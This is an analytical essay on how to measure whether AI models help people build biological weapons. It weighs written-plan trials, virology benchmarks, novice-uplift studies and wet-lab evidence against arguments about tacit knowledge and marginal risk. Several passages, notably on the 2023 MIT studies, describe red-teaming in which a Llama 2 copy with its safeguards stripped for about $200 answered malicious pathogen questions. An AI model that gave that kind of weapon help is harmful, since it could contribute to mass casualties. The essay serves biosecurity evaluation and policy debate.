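# Must AI help with bioweapons be proven by laboratory trials?

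## What uplift means and what paper-based tests have measured

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms or toxins that people spread to kill or sicken others. Terrorists have rarely used them. The Global Terrorism Database lists 209,706 attacks over about 50 years, and only 36 involved a biological weapon, according to *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) for the research organisation RAND. This seems to be partly because the work is difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use botulinum toxin and failed because its members did not understand the bacterium that makes it.

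Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might close gaps of that kind. They can explain laboratory methods and suggest why an experiment went wrong. AI developers, biosecurity researchers and advocates of open models (models that anyone can download and run) disagree about what evidence would show whether this makes a weapon easier to build. Some want controlled trials in which people do physical laboratory work with and without AI. Others would act on cheaper evidence, such as models' exam scores or experts' grades for attack plans written by volunteers, because waiting for trials could itself be harmful.

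### Uplift as a comparison

The dispute is over uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet or other resources they already have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, uses nearly the same definition, with "public tools" as the baseline. A chatbot that recites a dangerous fact provides no uplift if a search engine turns up the same fact in a minute. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if people with and without AI both did well on a dangerous task, that would be bad news, but safeguards on the AI would probably not be the remedy.

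Uplift can be measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose 10 people in 100 finish a task with the internet and 20 in 100 finish it with AI. The ratio is two and the difference is ten percentage points. If the numbers were 1 and 2, the ratio would still be two, but the difference would be only one point. If they were 50 and 60, the difference would again be ten points, but the ratio would be only 1.2. So neither figure means much without the baseline. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, encountered this problem with a test by the developer Anthropic. The internet-only baseline was 25% and the level for serious concern was a fivefold gain, or 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%.

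A related idea, marginal risk, is the risk a model adds beyond that created by existing tools, including the internet and already released models. A new model might provide large uplift over a search engine and still add little marginal risk, because people can already download something about as good.

It also matters whose performance improves. Novice uplift is uplift for people with little laboratory experience, and expert uplift is uplift for trained scientists. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds tests for AI models, guesses that the first offenders will be people who could almost have managed without AI and got a little extra help.

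Researchers have four main ways of looking for uplift, which differ in how close they come to a real attempt. The furthest from one is the knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key that researchers can use to compare models with human experts. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and question a model at length to see whether it provides rare or dangerous knowledge. Gupta and colleagues value this method for showing that a dangerous answer is possible, but it cannot by itself show that non-experts in general would do better. In a written-plan trial, some participants have AI and others do not, and experts grade the plans they write. A wet-lab trial makes the same comparison, but participants work with real biological materials in a laboratory. If researchers assign access to the AI at random, they have a randomized controlled trial and can attribute differences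 in results to the AI if these are larger than chance would explain.

Benchmarks, red-teaming and written plans are all paper-based tests, since their output is text. They make up most of the evidence, largely because they are cheaper than laboratory studies. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and that a large enough laboratory study costs millions. It considers only one wet-lab trial so far, by the organisation Active Site, large enough.

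### The written-plan trials

RAND called its 2024 project a red-team study, but it belongs with the written-plan trials because it had a comparison group. Mouton and colleagues asked teams of three researchers to play malicious groups planning a biological attack. The four scenarios had attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot labeled LLM A, and one also had a chatbot labeled LLM B. Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios, bringing the total from 12 to 15. Two of the extra teams had operational experience but little background in biology or chatbots, and the third was highly experienced with chatbots. Each team had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per member.

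Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged biological feasibility, *B*, and the security experts judged operational feasibility, *O*. The researchers then combined the two into a viability score, the geometric mean:

*V* = √(*B* × *O*)

A high rating on one count does little to offset a low rating on the other. A plan rated 5 and 1 scores 2.2 overall, lower than the 3.0 for a plan rated 3 on both.

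The teams with a chatbot scored slightly lower on average (3.30) than the internet-only teams (3.52). The p-value was 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time if the chatbots made no difference. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 below, but neither difference was statistically significant. No team's plan reached the satisfactory range.

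How much this null result is worth depends on what the trial could have detected. With so few teams, it could pick up a change of roughly one point on the nine-point scale. Detecting a difference of 0.22 would have taken a sample about ten times as large. Team membership also swamped everything else. The two teams short on biology and chatbot experience scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a chatbot, while the chatbot specialists scored 5.24, the best result of all. Their logs suggest that they owed this to careful reading of the academic literature and not to the model. (Only four experts graded their plan, and it skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.)

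People who doubted the danger welcomed the report as a negative result. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, shared it partly because the poster had earlier shared claims about the risk, but also noted that the result was sensitive to team make-up. Doubters could add that the exercise stopped before the physical work, which RAND expected to be harder than the planning. Mouton and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

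Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND had claimed too much in concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the experiment covered only planning. It was also a weak test because the models dated from summer 2023, and LLM A refused so many questions that its teams fell back on Google. The report is more careful than the conclusion Walsh quotes, and states that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk." The trial seems to be decent evidence that those chatbots, refusals included, gave no dramatic help with planning, but it provides little evidence about whether they gave modest help.

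OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, had more people and shorter tasks. The company recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each of five stages of making and using a weapon. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn a complete process. Graders marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which had involved AI.

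With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. The two groups used different models, so the experts' larger gains don't establish that experts benefit more from AI than beginners do. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one and spent some of their time dealing with its refusals. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

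OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant, and this became the controversial part. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05, so a single test on pure noise gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Ten independent tests on pure noise have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of giving at least one false alarm. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which reduces this risk by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests. With ten tests, each needs p below 0.005, so a result with p = 0.02 would no longer be significant, though it would be if it were the only test. The correction also makes real effects more likely to miss the cut-off. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups, which makes 50 comparisons; if it corrected for all of them, the cut-off fell to 0.001.

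Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was the wrong tool because it suits a search through many unrelated possibilities with no prior hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its report that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. Marcus also pointed out that on all five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached 8 out of 10, the score OpenAI had chosen as worrying. For comparison, five coin tosses all come up heads about once in 32 tries. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it.

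Marcus is persuasive on the main point, and OpenAI wrote that in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. His supporting figures are weaker. The same experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. And if five experts succeed at a task, at least four of them will be in the AI group by chance about 17% of the time. A single test chosen after seeing the data is also somewhat suspect, which is presumably why Marcus asked for a larger repeat with one test fixed in advance. The study is probably best read as suggestive evidence of a real but modest gain for experts using an unrestricted GPT-4.

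The practical meaning of such a gain was just as unclear. Under OpenAI's scoring rules, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so, as Walsh noted, someone who made one early mistake could score much like someone who knew nothing. A LessWrong discussion, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, raised the possibility that expert knowledge barely helped on these tasks, in which case an AI that supplies it would not help much either. Or the relevant knowledge may be so specialised that a biology PhD does not include it.

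Both trials tested GPT-4 or its contemporaries, which are many generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The method remains more relevant. In the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues recruited people with a little relevant coursework and had some plan with a model from the start and others without it. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. This separated the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts, who did not know which group a plan came from, sometimes rated the model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction. But the trial confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones.

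### The Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench

Testing the models themselves avoids having to recruit people. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes an obvious objection to the early tests, which is that a model that scores in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants may only be repeating things anyone could have looked up. Researchers mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to try to address this objection directly.

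VCT questions present a problem with a complex virology procedure, often with an image, and ask what is going on. The test's designers consulted virologists and wanted questions that were relevant to practice and had no answer online. They especially wanted to test tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people usually learn by practice or from colleagues. Each question lists several statements, and the answer must pick out exactly the correct ones. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

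Ho and Berg report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, outscored 94% of them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and note that it held even within the experts' own sub-areas. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the experts, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague, as a virologist with a failed experiment normally would.

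LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, measures whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover scientific literature, figures and tables, databases, DNA sequences, cloning and laboratory protocols. For the protocol questions, its designers inserted errors into published procedures and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that such errors resemble the ones people make in a laboratory, and add that a real attacker could look up the correct version. They consider VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench about biological risk. Models have also outscored the human experts on the parts of LAB-Bench that developers use most, so at least those parts have become too easy. A harder successor, *LABBench2* (2026), has more than 1,900 tasks and covers new areas such as experiment planning.

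VCT's co-developers have a strong argument that a high score matters. If a lack of practical know-how is what stops amateurs, and models now have more of it than most specialists, then one barrier is lower than it was. Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* describes the results as a sign that AI has surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge. Chow's *TIME* article, *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*, went further and described models as outperforming virologists at problem-solving in wet labs, although nobody in the comparison did any laboratory work.

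Sceptics reject that step. Part of tacit knowledge is physical, such as a steady hand or an eye for a culture that looks wrong. Written questions cannot test for this, or for the persistence to start again after a month of failures. Ho and Berg accept the point about physical skill but think sceptics give it too much weight, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles, and written questions can test some tacit knowledge. They conclude that a poor score on these benchmarks is a good sign of low added risk, while a high score is ambiguous. A high score is also ambiguous because VCT measures what the model knows, whereas uplift depends on what a person manages to get out of it.

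### Novices with AI on the same tests

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, tested this second link in a study published in February 2026. They gave novices questions from eight benchmarks, including VCT and LAB-Bench, and let them work for up to 13 hours on the longest task. Some had only ordinary internet search, while others could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from midway through, Claude Opus 4. Of the 57 participants, 47 had technical backgrounds and did the coding and long-form tasks. The other 10, who had mostly non-scientific backgrounds such as English or film, did the rest.

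The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and when performance improves, the odds ratio is always larger than the plain ratio of accuracies. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, a gain of about 12 percentage points, or roughly three and a half times as high. The effect is large by any of these measures, and it appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks.

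Three of the tests show how much the choice between ratio and difference matters:

| Test | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |

VCT has the largest ratio and the smallest difference.

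The novices with AI also beat the experts on VCT, where the experts scored 22.2%, and on two of the three other tests with an expert baseline. But the novices had up to an hour and a half per question, at least three times as long as the experts. The multiple-choice results also come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned.

The exception among the eight was a long virology design exercise, on which novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, a difference within the range of chance. All participants had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the step where AI helps most, finding the right source, though a mistake in the instructions to participants makes the scores harder to interpret.

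Safeguards seem to have done little. Among participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past them, unlike RAND's teams with LLM A about two years earlier. Novices with AI were still overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without AI.

Surprisingly, novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone. On a test of molecular biology methods, the best model working alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test on which people with AI beat every model, but some participants had found its questions online. Most novices tried to check what the models told them, and about half voiced uncertainty when different models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that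 deferring more to the models was associated with better scores, and think the novices may have trusted the models too little.

People worried about AI can take this to mean that the measured uplift is too low, because users will get better at drawing on what the models know. Sceptics can point out that much of a model's knowledge did not reach users, even when they only had to choose the right statements from a list.

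## The case for requiring laboratory evidence

The trials and benchmarks described so far produce only text, but an attacker has to make something physical. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the evidence, describes an attack as a series of stages. The attacker chooses a biological idea, finds the data for it (such as a pathogen's genome), turns the data into a live organism, grows and tests the organism, and releases it. Chatbots help mostly with the early stages. People who want laboratory evidence think attackers usually fail at the later ones. If so, a high score on a written test cannot show that anyone would get further than before.

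Better planning can increase the risk of an attack even when the physical stages are difficult. Suppose that 40% of would-be attackers can produce a workable plan, and that one in 1,000 of those completes the physical stages. Then 4 in 10,000 succeed. If AI raises the first figure to 80%, 8 in 10,000 succeed, so the absolute risk is still low but has doubled. Sceptics must therefore also argue that people who need a chatbot to write a plan would mostly fail in the laboratory anyway. This seems fairly plausible, since someone with good laboratory skills can usually read the literature unaided. If it is true, the number of workable plans could double while the number of weapons hardly changed, and a written test would not reveal this.

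AI developers have used this argument too. Peppin and colleagues note that OpenAI rated its 2024 o1 models a limited risk partly because making a biological threat takes hands-on skills that OpenAI believed the models could not replace.

### Tacit knowledge and the historical cases

Much of the historical support comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former US and Soviet weapons programmes. Kathleen Vogel, who also studies biological weapons, worked with her on *The Anthrax Diaries*, an anthropology of biological warfare, and wrote *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, about how to assess bioweapons threats.

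In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would put weapons within reach of untrained people, and that they keep mistaking written instructions for skill. A protocol contains only what its writer could put into words. Other knowledge is held by individuals, who may not know they have it, or by teams, where it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Some also lies in how an organisation arranges its work. Protocols also need adapting to each new site, because water, equipment and reagents differ. On this view, a chatbot's troubleshooting advice is more written instruction. Novices cannot tell which parts of it are wrong, and experts who spot the errors still have to test the advice in the laboratory.

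Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers, at a Russian institute, sent samples and extensive protocols to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to make the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists came from Russia to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years. Similarly, another plant could not produce a smallpox weapon without the weapon's designers on site.

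Better advice did solve part of the problem at Stepnogorsk, but it came from people who were there in person. An AI adviser falls between the protocol and the visiting team. It can answer questions, but it cannot notice a mistake that the user does not think to mention. Good advice might have prevented some failed experiments during the three years of adaptation, but someone still had to do the rest of the work. The comparison with terrorism is also loose, because Stepnogorsk was a production plant in a state programme and a small group might settle for much less.

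Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave further examples in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Leading virologists recruited by the Soviet institute Vector needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from scientists at an established weapons facility. Veterans of the American programme, which started from nothing, told her it took about two decades to reach that point. A former Soviet scientist told her it would be easy for terrorists to make an anthrax weapon, but he changed his mind after she had him go through the stages one by one.

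This is good evidence that documents and general expertise were not enough. But the US programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, so neither can show how much an AI adviser that answers questions at any hour would help.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo is closer to the present worry, and it appears to have failed in different ways. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of their Tokyo headquarters. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody suspected an attack, and a later survey of doctors at 39 medical facilities found no cases of the disease. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that the cult used a strain meant for vaccinating animals, which is generally harmless to healthy people. The liquid contained too few spores and was too thick to spray well, and the sprayer kept breaking down.

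A competent adviser could have told the cult that its strain was harmless, but advice could not have supplied a virulent one. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, a study of why the programme failed, identifies acquiring a virulent strain as a major challenge and dissemination as another. Advice might have made the sprayer easier to engineer, but the cult would still have had to build and test it.

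The cult also tried and failed at least three times to use botulinum toxin. *Biosecurity Threat Posed by Botulinum Toxin* attributes those failures to errors in making the toxin or in spreading it. If RAND is right that the members did not understand the bacterium, a chatbot might have been able to correct some of these errors. The cult did not lack determination, and it succeeded with the nerve agent sarin, which killed 20 people in two attacks. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a Center for a New American Security study led by former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, drew on interviews with former members. It concluded that the cult succeeded with sarin partly because it could buy what it needed on the open market.

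The Soviet plants had good instructions and still struggled, which supports the sceptics. But Aum made some basic mistakes, so a knowledgeable adviser might have helped it more.

### SecureBio's reply

Writing for SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak replied in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. They think learning to follow a whole protocol reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adjust a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They accept that diagnosing unfamiliar failures is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills.

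Many people have those skills. Jia and colleagues note that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some still at school, compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. These figures show that people can learn laboratory work quickly, but mostly with teachers and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker would lack.

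The claim about the simplest route matters more, but it is hard to check in public because publishing the evidence would mean describing the route. SecureBio's own scale also gives the sceptics some support, since it lists adjusting a protocol to local conditions among the slower skills, and Stepnogorsk spent three years doing this. The two sides may also be discussing different outcomes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means a finished weapon, which has to be scaled up, stabilised and spread, whereas SecureBio's article is about producing a pathogen. The difference matters a great deal for anthrax, which hardly ever passes between people, and less for a contagious disease.

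The barrier can also change. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already lowered it somewhat. Automation could lower it further. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a Shanghai laboratory called AutoDNA, where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People built and stocked the laboratory, and stepped in when equipment failed, and Turner does not think it shows that novices could do dangerous work. A failure that looks like missing skill can also come from wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that chatbots frequently misled participants in the largest wet-lab trial.

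SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* treats how much expertise is truly tacit as an empirical question, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably agree that it needs data. But she wants researchers to observe how scientists use AI in real experiments, and does not ask specifically for randomized trials with novices. She also wants them to judge a technology by its effect on the whole process from design to weapon. By that standard, a wet-lab trial that covers a few tasks is incomplete too.

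### The 2023 studies and the internet baseline

Tacit knowledge is one reason to doubt text-based evidence. Advocates of open models usually emphasise a second reason, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that from existing sources. Two early studies from Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) show why they emphasise it.

In the first, Emily Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students without scientific training to find out what chatbots could tell them about causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named candidate pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. The researchers concluded that language models would make such pathogens widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

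The second concerned open models directly. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They used two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2, the ordinary version and another that outside developers had altered to remove its safeguards. They could also search the web.

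Gopal and colleagues told participants to make openly malicious requests. They reasoned that a future model with excellent safeguards would refuse every dangerous request, and that they could imitate this with requests so blatant that even Llama 2 would refuse them. Llama 2 nearly always did, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the necessary information, although one came very close. The researchers then got each missing piece from the altered model, but they already knew what to ask. They estimated that training such a model cost $3 million to $6 million and removing its safeguards about $200.

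Neither study included a group that used only the internet. Gopal and colleagues compared two chatbots, so they could show that safeguards matter and that releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) lets others remove those safeguards, but not that the altered chatbot was more useful than a search engine. They replied that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. People use chatbots for things they could look up because a chatbot is quicker, explains difficult material simply and helps them judge whether an idea is feasible, and this convenience affects what people do.

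That is a reasonable account of how uplift might arise, but it makes the missing internet-only group more important. If chatbots mainly save time and effort, people with only the internet should make less progress in the same three hours, and the study could easily have tested this.

Advocates of requiring laboratory evidence argue that if search engines or existing models already provide the same help as a new model, keeping the new one closed prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of openness, such as letting outside researchers inspect the model for flaws. They therefore think that people who want restrictions should first show that the new model provides more help. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others used this idea to assess open models in early 2024, and Kapoor and Bommasani later wrote the December 2024 review with Peppin and others.

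### How the 2024 review has aged

Peppin and colleagues found four studies of whether language models help people plan attacks. Soice's had no internet baseline. RAND's and OpenAI's had one and found no statistically significant uplift, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full details. The review concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. It asked for studies with clear controls that covered the whole chain, and for more attention to specialised biological models than to general chatbots. Its authors also wrote that dismissing the danger would be irresponsible. (Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, companies that release model weights.)

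Even in 2024 the conclusion was somewhat stronger than the evidence, because RAND's and OpenAI's trials could easily have missed moderate effects. The evidence on physical barriers can also be interpreted in more than one way. A table in the review, adapted from a 2018 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, rates the barriers to making different kinds of pathogen as medium or high. Yet for one of the medium categories it lists only common laboratory skills and basic equipment, which is close to SecureBio's position. Similarly, Peppin and colleagues find reassurance in an estimate that only 30,000 people have the necessary skills and materials, while Gopal and colleagues cite Esvelt's figure of 30,000 researchers able to assemble an influenza virus as a reason for concern.

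Two years later, the part about information looks out of date. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using AI did much better on written and computer-based tasks than novices using only the internet. Later evidence gives more support to the part about physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that uplift is now real but mainly affects digital tasks, and that controlled laboratory studies still find practical skill a substantial barrier. It also reports that researchers have used specialised models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. Nobody has published a comparable result for a new human pathogen.

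### Beam and the moving baseline

Reflection AI applied the marginal-risk standard to Beam, its first open model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates the model's biological risk "Limited", Reflection's term for no material change relative to comparable open models.

The results of knowledge benchmarks alone would have looked alarming. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the reference score for experts is 31%. The 12 open models that Reflection compared with it also scored higher than the experts. Most of these models were general-purpose, which is evidence against the 2024 advice to focus on specialised ones. On another test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk requests, the second-best result of the 13 models, but refusals offer limited protection when anyone can alter the model.

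Reflection AI also ran a written-plan trial with 20 people who had no scientific or technical education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, the same virus as in the MIT study, with no source except their assigned model. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted indicators.

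The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. If the choice of model made no difference, that score could just as easily have appeared in the Beam group. The absence of a high score among ten Beam users also rules out little. Even if a quarter of all such users could produce a good plan, a sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

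Reflection acknowledged that the trial was small and the difference not statistically significant, but still concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no internet-only group, an omission critics had also found in the 2023 studies. It does provide weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, which was the question Reflection needed to answer under its own rule. The company also wrote that its wet-lab trials, intended for more capable models, were at an early stage, so it released Beam without laboratory evidence for or against uplift.

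Another weakness of the rule is that its baseline moves with each release. Suppose each new open model raises the chance of a successful attack by 5% over the last one, and each developer considers the increase immaterial. After 15 releases, the risk would have about doubled, even though every release passed. A trial with 20 participants would have almost no chance of detecting a single 5% increase.

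Advocates can reply that the comparison is still correct for each decision, because withholding the sixteenth model would not remove the other fifteen. Beam itself probably didn't add much to what the best existing models could do. It led the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test by only 0.3 percentage points and came eighth or lower on several other biology tests. But each earlier release was also a decision that someone could have made differently. Comparing every new model with the internet alone, as well as with its predecessors, would at least show how much help the models had added in total. In a trial like Reflection's, this would take only another ten participants, though a trial that small would still detect only a very large change.

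## The case for acting on paper-based tests

People who would act on paper-based tests see the weakness of small trials as a reason for safeguards, because an engineered pandemic could kill millions and nobody could undo it. They think a developer should apply safeguards once it can no longer show that a model lacks the dangerous ability, rather than wait for proof that it does have it.

### Ruling out and ruling in

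Anthropic built this reasoning into its testing. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report that accompanies the model) separates tests that rule a danger out from tests that rule it in. Ruling out means showing that a model is below a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Ruling in means showing that the model has crossed the threshold, which is much harder and usually takes trials with people.

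Paper-based tests are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it, since a low score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous. Once models score well, the developer has to choose between keeping its ordinary safeguards until someone proves the models are dangerous and applying stronger ones until someone proves they are safe.

Too much caution is easier to correct than too little. A company that runs a model on its own servers can loosen filters that prove unnecessary. If the filters prove too weak, it can tighten them, but it cannot take back advice users have already received. The developer of an open model cannot even tighten the filters, because other people have copies of the model.

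Supporters of early action also doubt that the need for practical skill will keep people safe. Brent and McKelvey (*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, 2025) argue that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is evidence that a determined person can master difficult practical work, though explosives, unlike pathogens, do not have to be kept alive.

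### An expected-cost example

Suppose a developer is about to offer a new model on its own servers, and laboratory results are a year away. The developer can use either ordinary or strong safeguards for that year. The numbers below are invented.

| Assumption | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the model gives real help with a pandemic weapon | 10% |
| If it does, added chance of a successful attack that year | 1 in 1,000 |
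| Cost of the attack | $10 trillion |
| Share of the added risk that strong safeguards remove | 50% |
| Cost of strong safeguards, including lost research | $100 million |

The expected harm avoided is 0.10 × 0.001 × $10 trillion × 0.50, or $500 million, which is five times the cost of the safeguards. The developer should therefore apply them, even though it thinks the model is 90% likely to be harmless.

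The cost of the attack is probably the least speculative number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that COVID-19 would cost the world nearly $8.5 trillion in output over two years, and a separate estimate of about $16 trillion in total harm to the United States alone.

The other numbers are much less certain, and because they are multiplied together, an error of more than fivefold in any one could reverse the conclusion. The argument from tacit knowledge is largely about the added chance of an attack. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the safeguards avoid only $50 million of harm, half of what they cost. The marginal-risk argument is about the share of risk that safeguards remove. If an attacker can switch to an open model that is nearly as good, that share might be 5% instead of 50%, and the safeguards would again avoid only $50 million of harm.

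A laboratory trial could still change the decision in this example. If it lowered the estimated chance of real help from 10% to 1%, the developer should drop the safeguards.

*AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) describes an Anthropic report on people who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That suggests some people have tried to use AI to develop bioweapons, but "could support" may cover a lot of work with no hostile purpose.

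Experts' estimates are much higher than the invented ones. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on VCT. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already had.

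A rise of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times the added risk in the example (10% of 1 in 1,000), but the two are not directly comparable because the survey concerned AI in general and counted much smaller disasters. The survey is also weak evidence that the benchmark predicts attacks, since it records experts' beliefs about what would follow from a high score, which nobody has been able to check. It does show that many specialists would take such a score seriously.

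### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic was arguing for early action by July 2023, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity experts on steps in making bioweapons that require specialised knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. AI models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei projected a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards, and he urged Congress to make policy for the technology expected by then. The testimony only outlined the findings, so outsiders could not check the projection.

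Two months later the company adopted Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which ties safeguards to capability thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measures this help against the tools available in 2023, so its baseline doesn't change when new models come out, unlike the baseline Reflection used for Beam.

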